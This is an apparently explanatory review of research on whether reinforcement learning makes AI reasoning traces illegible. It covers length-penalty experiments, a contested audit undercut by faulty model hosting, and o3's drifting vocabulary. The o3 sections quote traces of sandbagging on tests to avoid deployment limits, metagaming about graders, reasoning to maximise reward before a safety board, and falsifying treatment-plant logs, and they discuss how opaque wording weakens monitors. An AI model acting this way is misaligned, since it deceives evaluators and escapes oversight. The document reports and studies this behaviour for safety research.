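The model increased its reward by writing less, but it also made more mistakes. If it had found a compressed code that preserved the reasoning, its accuracy should not have fallen. However, it had little chance to find one, because it had only one billion parameters and was trained for 50 steps with a fairly strong KL penalty.

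Luc Feron and a co-author used a gentler penalty in *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a set of experiments from early 2026. A wrong answer earned 0, however short. A correct answer earned:

reward = 1 − α × S((length − mean length) / standard deviation)

The mean and standard deviation come from the correct attempts at the same problem, and S rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With α at 0.4, a correct attempt of average length earns 0.8, and one a standard deviation shorter earns about 0.89. An incorrect attempt can't make up for its wrong answer by being short.

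Feron and his co-author cut the output of Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, to about 15% of its original length and saw no degenerate text. Accuracy on a recent mathematics competition held up in the runs they plotted. They didn't score legibility, so the finding depends on what they noticed while reading, though gibberish would have been hard to miss.

The experimenters did measure faithfulness, by planting hints in multiple-choice questions and looking at cases where the hint changed the answer. Qwen3-4B and two other small models were more likely to say in the trace that they had relied on the hint when trained with a stronger penalty. Shorter traces were more faithful to begin with, but at the strongest penalty that accounted for only about 41% of the increase, and the experimenters couldn't explain the rest.

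The wording stayed readable, but the penalty made the model less accurate on some tasks and its traces somewhat less useful to a monitor. When asked to count the spelling mistakes in a long text, the original Qwen3-4B checked every word and was right 94% of the time. After training with the penalty, it sometimes checked whole paragraphs at once, and its accuracy fell to 84%. On two programming tasks, the most compressed version often left out code that it should have copied unchanged. A second model reading the traces couldn't detect these omissions, because the first model never mentioned them there.

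Research on a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, also finds a cost to monitors. The team behind *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) compressed its traces, which lowered monitorability, and then trained it further to recover the loss. They define recovery as follows, where M is monitorability:

share recovered = (M after further training − M compressed) / (M original − M compressed)

On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the further training recovered 42.4% of the average loss and kept 82.2% of the token savings. On AIME it recovered 23.6% and kept 72.5%. Accuracy stayed level or improved on both tests. Compression therefore hurt monitoring, and the team could reverse only part of the damage without giving up most of the savings. These scores can't show whether the monitor encountered words it couldn't interpret or had fewer steps to read.

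Shorter traces are not always harder to oversee. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) counts brevity as part of legibility, citing evidence that wordy traces hinder weaker models acting as overseers. OpenAI, however, found that monitorability improves as its models reason for longer. Both findings could hold if extra steps help monitors but repetition hinders them. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* tested length budgets alongside other training pressures and found nonsensical tokens especially in runs with a high sampling temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely.

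## An audit of fourteen models and the rerun that weakened it

1a3orn based the view that odd traces are mostly human shorthand partly on an impression from reading hundreds of them. Arun Jose had already tried to measure the problem in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, testing fourteen models and finding frequent gibberish in several, including DeepSeek-R1. People repeatedly cited the result in arguments about whether reinforcement learning makes traces illegible. In April 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist repeated the R1 test on another company's servers for *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, and the gibberish disappeared.

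### What Jose measured

Jose gave each model questions from GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science benchmark, after removing the multiple-choice answers to make the questions harder. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the traces for illegibility, with higher scores for text that is harder to read. He also cut traces into chunks of about 5,000 characters and had GPT-4o score each chunk. These excerpts come from R1's attempt to work out how many products a chemical reaction would give:

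| Illegibility score | Excerpt |
|---|---|
| 1 | "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out how many organic products are formed" |
| 3 | "Wait, perhaps people are thinking that elimination gives benzyne" |
| 5 | "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2" |
| 7 | "sending guilty ethan Benzyne A bridges C1 and C6" |
| 8 | "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one" |

Jose regards text that scores above 5 as difficult to monitor, although some relevant words survive even at 8.

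Ten of the fourteen were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3 235B, and six versions of Claude. The others were DeepSeek-V3, Moonshot's Kimi K2, and two smaller models trained to imitate R1's output. R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30, QwQ 3.78, and the two smaller models about 3.3. The Claude models scored lower, and all the other reasoning models sometimes produced illegible text.

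Jose thought reinforcement learning was the likely cause of the illegibility. DeepSeek-V3, which shares a pretrained model with R1 and R1-Zero, almost never wrote illegible text. The models that did always returned to clear prose for the final answer, so he doubted that they were simply losing coherence over a long text. Traces usually began clearly and deteriorated later, and they were worse on harder questions even after he adjusted for length. In the conference abstract, he reports that larger models trained in the same way tended to be less legible, but in his blog summary he calls illegibility mostly uncorrelated with size.

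### Cutting the trace where it stops making sense

To test whether models use the illegible text, Jose took traces from QwQ and cut each one at the point where chunks began to score 6 or more. He gave the remaining text back to QwQ as if the model had just written it, and made it answer immediately. Incorrect answers rose by 36%. In the abstract, he puts the loss of accuracy at 53%. He repeated the test with chunks of 500 characters, in case the larger ones were removing legible text too, and got similar results. He concluded that the illegible parts help the model.

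The test can't establish that, because the cut also removes every readable step after the first bad chunk. A commenter on Jose's post imagined a trace that adds four numbers correctly, with the word "marinade" scattered between the steps. The nonsense contributes nothing, but a model stopped before the first "marinade" would have to finish the sum without writing out the remaining steps.

Answering from an unfinished trace is also unfamiliar to the model, which could by itself lower accuracy. Caleb Biddulph, another commenter, had studied a model whose reasoning he believed was useless. When the model had to answer immediately, its performance still fell from 99.5% to 81.3%, and he attributed the drop to confusion over the missing text.

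The first commenter suggested deleting only the nonsense and fine-tuning the model on the cleaned traces so that it gets used to them. The commenter was 90% confident that performance would fall by no more than 3%. Jose expected a bigger fall for traces as garbled as those of OpenAI's o3, because models struggle to tell which words matter. When he asked a Claude model to explain one garbled passage, it could only reply that it was confused. Jose had wanted to run such an experiment but never got around to it.

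Jose's other test of QwQ is more informative because it compares attempts at the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions don't affect the result. He sampled 100 attempts at each question and checked whether the more legible ones were more often correct. The correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others, and averaged 0.061. A correlation of that size accounts for about 0.4% of the variation in correctness (0.061 squared). If QwQ had developed a code that worked better than English, its garbled attempts should have succeeded more often than its legible ones.

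Jose therefore thought a hidden code was unlikely. He gave more weight to vestigial reasoning, Biddulph's term for words that contribute no reasoning but are reinforced in training because they appear in successful attempts. Jose suggested that such words might still help by prompting the next step. Biddulph replied that he had meant words that don't help the trained model at all.

### The same test on another host

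Nostalgebraist had used R1 a lot and had usually found even its long traces fluent. Jose's excerpts looked more like "token soup", tokens picked almost at random from the model's vocabulary. They don't look much like a code either, because a code has to reuse its symbols for them to mean anything, and the stray words in the published excerpts, such as "Sibelius", show no sign of reuse.

Jose had accessed R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to competing hosting companies. The paper's R1 figures appear to come from a run in which every request went to a host called Targon. Nostalgebraist used Jose's code with the same 100 questions, three attempts at each, and the same judge, but sent the requests to a host called Novita.

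| R1 results | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The paper reports that 29.4% of R1 traces scored 7 or more. Nostalgebraist could not reproduce that number from any of the runs Jose had shared, but either figure is far from zero. Only three Novita traces scored as high as 5, and the judge's criticisms of them mostly concerned chemical notation, clumsy phrasing and repetition. A second rerun, with one attempt at every GPQA Diamond question, gave broadly similar results.

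In a first attempt, nostalgebraist ran R1 on both Novita and Azure. Azure's responses often contained no final answer, apparently because the model had reached a length limit while still reasoning, so nostalgebraist dropped Azure. That is a good reason to exclude a host, but the published comparison therefore includes only one alternative to Targon.

Emmons and colleagues gave R1 a much higher legibility score, which supports the rerun. They left out wrong answers, which would have removed some gibberish but probably not enough to explain the difference. In Jose's data, 18 of the 60 worst traces still led to correct or partially correct answers, and those 18 made up about a tenth of all traces that did. If a tenth of the traces they graded had been gibberish, R1's average could hardly have been much above 90%, but Emmons and colleagues reported 99.2%.

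### How a host can garble a good model

A host runs the software that turns a model's probabilities into text, and faults in that software can produce gibberish even when the model's parameters are intact. One setting that matters is the sampling temperature, T. If a token has probability p when T is 1, then at other temperatures its probability is proportional to:

p^(1/T)

Suppose one sensible token has a probability of 99.9%, and the remaining 0.1% is spread evenly over 100,000 senseless ones. The software picks a senseless token about once in 1,000 steps at a temperature of 1, once in 50 at 1.2, and once in 200 million at 0.6. DeepSeek recommends 0.6 in its instructions for *DeepSeek-R1*, to prevent "endless repetitions or incoherent outputs". Jose had also noticed that low temperatures reduce illegible text. Both R1 runs used the same configuration apart from the host, so temperature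 could explain the difference between them only if a host failed to apply the setting properly.

A stray token also becomes part of the text the model continues from, which can make the next token stranger. Longer traces give this more chances to happen. A faulty host could therefore produce the pattern that Jose attributed to training, in which traces start out clear and become increasingly disordered.

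In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described a fault of this sort in its own service. In late August 2025 it misconfigured some servers, which then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked Claude a question in English may have seen Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. So a clear final answer is weaker evidence of a healthy server than Jose assumed. But in nostalgebraist's experience, badly configured hosts garble R1's answers as well as its traces. A server fault therefore doesn't fully explain why Jose's models always answered clearly, and nostalgebraist did not identify what was wrong at Targon.

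Developers of open-weight models have little control over who runs them. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot found that wrong sampling settings caused many of the strange benchmark scores users had reported for K2 Thinking. It then found widespread differences between outside hosts and its own service. Its tests for hosts now include a mathematics benchmark with very long outputs, which exposes faults that short tests miss. These include errors in the cache where a server keeps its earlier computations and damage from quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory.

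These differences can be large on GPQA Diamond, the benchmark Jose used. The Decoder, in *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, reported results for the open-weight model GLM-4.6 from fifteen hosts. The model scored around 80% on two hosts and below 40% on two others. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, the research group that ran those tests, calls bugs and instability at hosts the biggest source of evaluation errors.

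### Why accuracy matters more than quantization

Before the rerun, Jose had defended his R1 results by arguing that the illegible traces seemed to come from the more faithful copies of the model. As he remembered it, the hosts with readable traces were the ones labelled as running a quantized version. But his configuration file had requested Targon's 8-bit version, and nostalgebraist believes both hosts used 8-bit quantization.

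Better labels might not have settled the matter, because knowing a host's quantization isn't always enough to predict how well the model will perform, as Willison points out. DeepSeek also no longer offers R1 through its own service, so there is no official copy for comparison.

Accuracy is a more direct check, because a fault in a deployment should make a model worse at its task. R1 did better on Novita. It gave correct answers about 4 percentage points more often there, which could easily be chance with roughly 300 attempts on each host. It gave incorrect answers about 11.5 points less often, a difference of roughly three standard errors if all attempts are treated as independent, although the three attempts at each question are not fully independent. Most of the improvement came from answers that were partially correct on Novita instead of wrong.

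The errors were also concentrated where Targon's traces were worst. On questions where those traces averaged 7 or more, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. That gap probably exaggerates the benefit of switching hosts, because choosing questions where Targon's traces went badly selects some unlucky attempts. A second run on Targon might also have done better on those questions. The overall comparison doesn't have this problem.

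### What Jose conceded and what he defends

In his reply to nostalgebraist, Jose called the rerun "pretty convincing" and accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated his results. He agreed that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He said he should have compared R1's capabilities across hosts instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels. He thought in retrospect that some of the results would have made a mildly interesting blog post.

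Jose still thinks his truncation and correlation tests are interesting and that QwQ makes some use of illegible text. He suspects that the results for Alibaba's models depend less on the host, but he isn't confident.

Jose also disputed how much the accuracy figures prove. Nostalgebraist had concluded that the gibberish was not helping R1 reach the right answer. Jose replied that unreadable text might help a model, even if readable text would help more. A model might do best with a clear trace, less well with a partly garbled one, and worst if it has to stop where the garbling starts. The rerun compares clear traces with garbled ones, so it can't show what happens when the model stops early. Nostalgebraist agreed, saying the claim was only that R1 could do better with legible reasoning. Nostalgebraist also suspected that R1 would lose little by stopping early, but called this a hunch.

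Jose's point matters for oversight because a model may do some of its reasoning in a passage that no monitor can read. The point gives less support to the idea that reinforcement learning will drive models toward gibberish, because outcome rewards should tend to preserve clear traces if those traces work better.

### What a model judge counts as illegible

L. Bernick also had trouble reproducing R1's illegible traces while trying to extend Jose's work. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (Bernick, 2026) covers how hard it is to reproduce illegible reasoning in open models and the limits of using a language model to detect it. In a comment on Jose's post, Bernick reported that different judges gave inconsistent scores, and that the judges might be reacting to features like Chinese words that made sense in context. Bernick considers the scores useful as a first filter, but perhaps too imprecise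 to show whether a model relies on its illegible text.

Other readers had told Jose that his judge sometimes gave high illegibility scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. He thought this was a smaller problem than the hosting. This scoring error could still distort his finding about harder questions, because a correct argument about an advanced chemistry problem is harder to follow than one about an easy problem.

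Using several judges only partly solves this. *CLORE* (2026), a paper on making reasoning more efficient, averages the scores of three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to reduce the bias of any one judge. Each judge estimates what percentage of a response is "illegible or task-irrelevant", so a readable digression counts against a trace, as corrupted text does. Averaging doesn't remove errors the judges share or the effects of this broad definition.

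Trace length is another confounder. Bernick gave QwQ complete traces and found that those with higher illegibility scores led to more correct answers, but found no such effect after controlling for length.

### Which results still stand

Jose's result for R1 did not recur in the rerun, which makes his case against reinforcement learning much weaker. He had relied on the contrast between R1 and DeepSeek-V3, but on Novita R1, like DeepSeek-V3, wrote no gibberish. His findings about late passages and harder questions now need confirmation on hosts that someone has checked, as do the scores of R1's two imitators. Their 3.3, compared with R1's new 2.28, would suggest that they are less legible than R1, which would be odd.

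QwQ needs a rerun most urgently because both of Jose's tests of usefulness depend on it. A little evidence supports his guess that its results were less sensitive to the host. A server fault should make garbled attempts less accurate, but QwQ's garbled attempts were about as accurate as its clear ones. This is only a hint, because noise in the judge's scores would also weaken any correlation between clarity and accuracy.

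Emmons and colleagues reported a high legibility score for Qwen3 235B, so its traces are unlikely to contain frequent gibberish. A rerun would be weak evidence about the effect of outcome rewards alone, because Alibaba fine-tuned the model on clean traces twice, once after a stage of reinforcement learning.

The hosting objection doesn't apply to Claude's good scores, because a server fault would make traces look worse. But customers see only summaries of the Claude 4 models' traces, so unless Jose had special access, GPT-4o may have graded summaries rather than full traces for some of the six Claude models.

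A rerun of R1-Zero would reveal the most about reinforcement learning because R1-Zero is the cleaner test of outcome rewards. Jose's illegibility score for R1-Zero is only 0.29 higher than his discredited score for R1, even though DeepSeek worked hard to make R1 readable. If training explained most of the illegibility, the gap should have been larger, so a faulty host may have inflated R1-Zero's score too.

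## OpenAI's o3 and the GPT-5 models: strange words in frontier traces

OpenAI's o3 is the strongest evidence against the claim that reasoning traces stay legible under reinforcement learning. It was one of the most capable models available when OpenAI released it in 2025, and its raw traces contain passages such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Faulty hosting probably caused R1's gibberish in Jose's audit, but it is unlikely to explain these passages, because OpenAI runs o3 itself and the same few odd words keep recurring in its traces.

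Much of what outsiders know about these traces comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo and OpenAI tested whether extra training could stop o3 from scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The first author, Apollo's Bronson Schoen, has probably read more raw traces than anyone else, according to a colleague cited in The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*.

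### A few words, used constantly

o3's favourites include "overshadow", "illusions", "disclaim", "vantage", "parted" and "marinade". All of them are ordinary English words, but o3 often puts them where no ordinary meaning fits. In one trace it considers whether people could catch it giving wrong answers on purpose. "They will see we purposely purposely answered incorrectly" is clear enough, but the same passage includes "they might vantage" and "they may suspect hamper". A monitor would have no trouble flagging this trace, even though a reader can't follow every step.

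Schoen and colleagues compared how often words occur in o3's traces and in web text from 2017. "Overshadow" occurred up to 60,000 times as often in the traces. Such ratios can be this large partly because the words are rare in web text. If a word occurs once in 10 million words of web text, 60,000 times that rate is about once in every 170 words.

The odd words were more common on GPQA's science questions than in the tests for scheming, so the strange scenarios in those tests can't be the cause. It is also less likely that o3 uses the words to hide misbehaviour, since it uses them more when answering chemistry questions.

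These counts are evidence that the excerpts weren't picked for their strangeness. 1a3orn had suspected that they were selected from about one trace in a thousand, but withdrew the suggestion after another commenter pointed to the figures. Schoen adds that the study nearly always shows random examples alongside the chosen ones. 1a3orn still suspects that the choice of scenarios matters, because "overshadow" might look like filler in a trace about grade-school arithmetic but seem more meaningful in one about deception.

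Nostalgebraist compared o3 with R1 on the same GPQA question about an organic molecule. R1's trace discusses, in full sentences, whether one carbon atom can carry both a fluorine atom and a hydroxyl group. o3's trace starts with some recognisable chemistry about the shape of the ring, then says "Let's vantage illusions parted" and, a little later, "Team musicals overshadow". In nostalgebraist's experience, this is typical of o3, whose traces on such questions start out odd but legible and soon stop making sense.

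### Whether the words do anything

Nostalgebraist also asked o3 to think about a string of words that o3 often uses until it understood them. o3 counted letters, tried synonyms and tested a simple cipher. It then began repeating the words, writing one fourteen-word sequence fourteen times before it added "(lol)" and went back to ciphers. It went through several more such loops and never remarked that it was producing the text it was trying to explain.

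Nostalgebraist takes this as a sign that the words carry no hidden meaning. Schoen objects that o3 handles its trace and its conversation with the user in separate channels, so its confusion about a phrase in the prompt may be weak evidence of how it uses the phrase in its trace. But o3 was looping and puzzling over the words within a single trace, which weakens the objection. A model could still make some use of a word that it can't define.

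Schoen and nostalgebraist disagree less than their exchanges suggest. Schoen thinks the long repetitions almost certainly do nothing, but that some individual uses of the words help. Nostalgebraist also sees a gradual transition from the loops to uses that are "more plausibly useful, albeit opaque", and suspects that simply removing the words from a trained model would harm it. They disagree about how the words got into the traces.

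### What o3 wrote before its safety training

In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and OpenAI's Jenny Nitishinskaya later examined an earlier version of o3 that had received some of its capabilities training (reinforcement learning to make the model better at tasks) but no safety training. The post is the best public evidence of what capabilities training does to a frontier model's traces, although it doesn't describe the rewards in detail. Schoen believes that all developers use some form of length penalty, so the training may have penalized long traces.

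Metagaming is reasoning about grading or oversight that the task itself doesn't mention. This version of o3 did more of it as training went on. In the alignment tests, the share of traces that mentioned being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. In one scenario, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer traces weren't the cause.

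Early in this stretch of training, the model rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later it used these words more often, and a larger share of the uses referred to graders or overseers outside the scenario. This semantic drift matters for oversight because a monitor looking for "reward" or "grader" could miss a passage about the "scoreboard".

"Redwood" moved further from its usual meaning. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, but o3 used the name for almost anything to do with evaluation, deception or alignment. Across five test scenarios, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had reported that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being evaluated but wrongly attributed the test to Redwood. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that this may not have been a mistake if "Redwood" had become the model's general word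 for such tests. In that case, METR misread the model's reasoning by taking the word literally.

"Myself" may be another example. Schoen thinks o3 often uses it for the part of the model that writes the trace, rather than for ChatGPT, the assistant that replies. Nostalgebraist has mostly seen uses that could be replaced by "I" or "we", along with phrases such as "Myself (the assistant)" that don't fit the theory. OpenAI always begins its instructions by telling the model that it is ChatGPT, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. OpenAI has also released too few of these traces to settle the question.

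Semantic drift is also harder to find than strange vocabulary. Word counts easily pick out "overshadow", but Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to spot "watchers" and the others. Their measurement is limited because the words were rare at the start, which leaves few early uses to compare with later ones, and because they chose the five scenarios for technical convenience.

1a3orn is unimpressed by the change, and says that bored nine-year-olds could invent a stranger language in five minutes. Schoen isn't claiming that an alien language has appeared, though this is a fair reply to anyone who expects one. The metaphor in "watchers" is easy to guess, but even an ordinary word like "redwood" can mislead a reader.

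### How much a reader can still learn

Much of the earlier version's reasoning is intelligible. In one scenario, it has answered a private survey and must send a copy to a safety board that may block its upgrades. It writes, "Hence we must decide what to answer to board to maximize final reward". Other phrases are only roughly clear, such as "They can inspect vantage of conversation". One description from the debate compares these traces to hurried notes on a phone, which would baffle anyone except their author but are not in a new language.

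A reader can usually tell that the model is thinking about graders, but it is much harder to tell why the model acts as it does. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had difficulty telling whether the model believed it was in training or in an evaluation, partly because it used such terms interchangeably. Schoen wrote in a reply to readers of *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight* that a trace is often "compatible with many mutually exclusive stories" about the model's reasons.

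In one scenario, the model reads that scoring above a threshold on a science test will stop its deployment. In a trace that Schoen quotes, the model decides that the test must be meant to detect "cunning", and answers badly on purpose. The passage can be read as a motive, but when the researchers varied the scenario, they couldn't confirm that this reasoning had caused the behaviour, so even a fairly readable motive may be unfaithful.

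### Fine-tuning on traces and the repetition

The long loops of "disclaim" and "illusions" are much rarer in the earlier version of o3. Schoen had assumed that capabilities training produced them, and was surprised that they seemed to come mostly from the safety training that followed. Some of the strange wording appeared before safety training, since the trace about cunning contains the phrase "overshadow parted illusions" in an otherwise understandable argument.

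According to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, these models can reason about safety policies through deliberative alignment. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how this method teaches a model the text of safety rules and trains it to reason about them explicitly before it answers. The method includes supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces. This apparently made o3's writing messier, though imitating examples might be expected to tidy it up.

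Schoen doesn't offer a mechanism. The examples may have come from a model with the same habits, in which case imitating them would strengthen those habits. This would fit Sullivan and Koller's theorem, in which the limit on drift under fine-tuning depends on how close the examples are to human language.

The evidence that safety training is to blame is suggestive but not conclusive. Schoen compared two versions of one model, but published only a few traces from the earlier version and didn't report how often the repetition occurred in either. The earlier version came from partway through capabilities training, so the rest of that training could also have contributed. Schoen accepts that the comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning on traces necessarily harms legibility.

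The content of the traces also changed between the two versions. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a treatment plant's logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons or to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight, and OpenAI is still trying to determine which. But in the science-test scenario, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

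### GPT-5 and its successors

o3's vocabulary survived into later models. Sullivan and Koller reprint part of a GPT-5 trace from METR's evaluation, which reads "Ear illusions" shortly before the model announces its final code steps. METR found more in the next generation, which it describes in *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* (2025). The word "illusions" turns up at every stage:

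| Model | Excerpt |
|---|---|
| o3 before safety training | "The final reward of this conversation (makes illusions) may test" |
| o3 as released | "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" |
| GPT-5 | "Ear illusions." |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | "some may be invalid due to banned crates or code illusions" |

The last of these is the easiest to interpret. The model was deciding whether to reuse existing solutions to programming problems, and "code illusions" probably means code that looks right but doesn't work. Other parts of its traces resemble V3.2's shorthand. In a scenario where an executive named Kyle is trapped and in danger, it wrote "if Kyle incapacitated perhaps wipe stops", which leaves out a verb but is easy to understand.

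METR looked for signs that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was deliberately underperforming in 81 traces: 30 from scenarios that tempt a model to do harm, 20 from tests of its ability to plan sabotage, and 31 from AI research tasks. It found several instances of non-standard language. METR saw limited evidence that such language was less common than in GPT-5's traces, but thought the two models' reasoning was similar in character overall. The sample was too small for METR to draw confident conclusions.

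OpenAI assured METR that it had not directly trained the model to hide or obfuscate misaligned reasoning in its traces. METR did not verify this independently. Even if accurate, the assurance does not rule out other kinds of pressure on the traces, such as fine-tuning on examples in a particular style.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, had a different peculiarity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*:

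| Model | Reasoning tokens in non-Latin script | Per 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Robin Alpha | 0.012% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% | 55 |

The rate for GPT-5.3-Codex is about 34 times GPT-5's. Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense in place of the English ones, so most of this looks like the language mixing in DeepSeek's models rather than semantic drift. But the foreign words were more common when the model's reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops, which is harder to explain as language mixing.

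This measure misses strange English such as "Ear illusions", so GPT-5's traces may have been unclear despite its low score, and the jump in GPT-5.3-Codex doesn't mean its traces are 34 times harder to read.

Evidence on OpenAI's other models is mixed. Two published GPT-5.2 traces contain none of o3's odd words, though a commenter who examined them found their reasoning style similar to o3's. Schoen says that traces from some newer GPT-5 models read much more like a polished assistant's prose. A separate problem is that GPT-6 Astra does more of its reasoning out of human view.

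METR (2026) had access to raw traces from GPT-5.6 Sol for an evaluation it published in June. Repeating the o3 word counts on traces like these would show whether the old vocabulary has faded, but outsiders need OpenAI's cooperation to do it. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve both of METR's reports. METR says it did not change the earlier report's conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could have blocked some of them.

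Panfilov and colleagues (2026) also found passages that people can't read in the traces of closed models, in addition to the strange text that OpenAI and its evaluators have published.

### The case that o3 is an outlier

Nostalgebraist and 1a3orn think that o3's strangeness comes from the way OpenAI trained it, not from reinforcement learning in general. Nostalgebraist has read traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and several other families, and has found nothing nearly as odd. Some of those models are more capable than o3, and some probably had more reinforcement learning. Claude's traces are also much easier to read than o3's. Nostalgebraist argues that if o3's style were the normal result of training for correct answers, another developer using a simple training method should have produced it by accident.

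Nostalgebraist also sees a resemblance between these traces and the ordinary replies of OpenAI's models, which overuse certain phrases. One version of GPT-5.2 habitually announced, often in a heading, that it wanted to say something gently but firmly. This makes it plausible that something in OpenAI's training produces verbal tics in general, and that o3's traces are an extreme case.

1a3orn thinks the tics are a defect, and that better training would remove them and somewhat improve performance. The success of more readable models partly supports this view, because it shows that a model can do without o3's vocabulary. OpenAI might still have been unable to remove that vocabulary from o3 without some downside.

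The argument works well for the nonsense loops, which nobody has reported on this scale outside OpenAI, but less well for semantic drift. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found the new uses of "watchers" and "scoreboard" by reading large numbers of traces and comparing versions of one model from different points in training. Someone reading finished traces from Kimi or Gemini would probably not notice a similar change. Readable traces are also weaker evidence if the developer put training pressure on them, as DeepSeek did with R1 and V3.2.

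R1-Zero avoids that last problem because DeepSeek deliberately put no constraints on the content of its reasoning. Its faults were ordinary compared with o3's. But R1-Zero probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, so it doesn't show that reasoning trained this way would stay readable with as much reinforcement learning as o3 had.

o3 is also awkward for the claim that drift happens mainly in small or poorly regularized runs. o3's run was certainly not small. Its defenders can say that OpenAI regularized it poorly, but the published evidence doesn't reveal what kind of KL penalty OpenAI used, if any. Inferring poor regularization from the strange traces would make the claim impossible to refute.

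### The case that drift is the default

Schoen expects familiar words to take on new meanings when developers reward outcomes and do nothing to prevent it, and he thinks this is enough to weaken oversight. His critics sometimes overstate this claim. He doesn't think models will invent a new language or end up repeating "disclaim". He suspects that developers with very clean traces have put some pressure on them, intentionally or not. He also thinks there are probably remedies that take few resources, though nobody yet knows whether they would make traces less faithful.

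His evidence beyond OpenAI includes Meta's work on its Code World Model. Meta reported that gibberish usually lowers reward and becomes rarer early in reinforcement learning, but can increase later if some attempts containing gibberish succeed. This shows that training at another company can reinforce unreadable text, but not that words acquire new meanings or that unreadable text usually becomes common.

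Nostalgebraist objects that Schoen's view is compatible with any result, because strange traces are taken to confirm the default and clear ones to show that the developer used countermeasures. Nostalgebraist points out that Schoen first cited R1 as an example of illegibility, then attributed its legibility to DeepSeek's countermeasures when others disputed the example. Fine-tuning on traces, the one countermeasure whose effect on o3 is partly known, seems to have made o3's traces worse.

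Schoen replies that nostalgebraist treats different kinds of training pressure as one. Training a model to imitate traces that discuss safety rules could encourage repetition, while rewarding its traces for sounding like a helpful assistant could make them more polished and less honest. Schoen's distinction is reasonable, but it makes his explanation of other developers' clean traces harder to test, because outsiders rarely know which kind of pressure a model received. Both sides need large runs with published rewards and traces from several points in training.

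Without those, "default" is too strong. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied one run in depth. They say that more recent runs at OpenAI also show increasing metagaming, but don't report the same changes of meaning in them. The o3 results show that semantic drift can happen in a frontier run, but not how often it does. They fit the view of nostalgebraist, who has never claimed that clear English is guaranteed and thinks legibility depends on the starting model and on messy details of training.

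### Whether the successors count as separate evidence

1a3orn doubts that o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max each developed strange traces independently. Developers often train a new model on text from an older one before reinforcement learning begins, and 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI trained the GPT-5 series on o3's traces in this way. The newer models would then have picked up the strange wording from o3, and the three models would not be separate evidence that OpenAI's training regularly produces drift.

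OpenAI has not confirmed this, but the recurring vocabulary supports it. Sullivan and Koller found that separate reinforcement learning runs developed different linguistic habits even when they started from the same model and used the same data. If GPT-5's vocabulary had drifted independently, it should therefore have picked up some new recurring words. Instead, "illusions" and "Redwood" reappear, which suggests a common source. That source could be o3's traces or a shared starting model. Either way, the three models provide closer to one independent piece of evidence than three.

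One commenter asked why OpenAI wouldn't remove the unreadable traces before reusing them. If almost every o3 trace contains some odd wording, as the commenter suggested, a strict filter would leave very little to train on. The drift from one bad run could then persist through several generations of models, even if no later run added any.

GPT-5.3-Codex is unlikely to have inherited its use of non-Latin text from GPT-5 or GPT-5.2 Robin Alpha, which used almost none. Nostalgebraist says a new quirk from OpenAI is what one would expect under the outlier theory, but concedes that this is an explanation after the fact. Schoen objects to inventing a new training fault for each new oddity. The figures partly support Schoen, since they show something new in a later frontier model, but the change is mostly language mixing, and the model also comes from OpenAI.

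## Claude models: readable traces and the training that may explain them

Anthropic's Claude models are the usual counterexample to o3, because recent versions are more capable than o3 and their traces are much easier to read. But Anthropic has put pressure on those traces in several ways, some accidental, which may be why they are so readable. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic disclosed in some detail what it did, but much less about how far this changed the traces.

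### What outsiders know about Claude's traces

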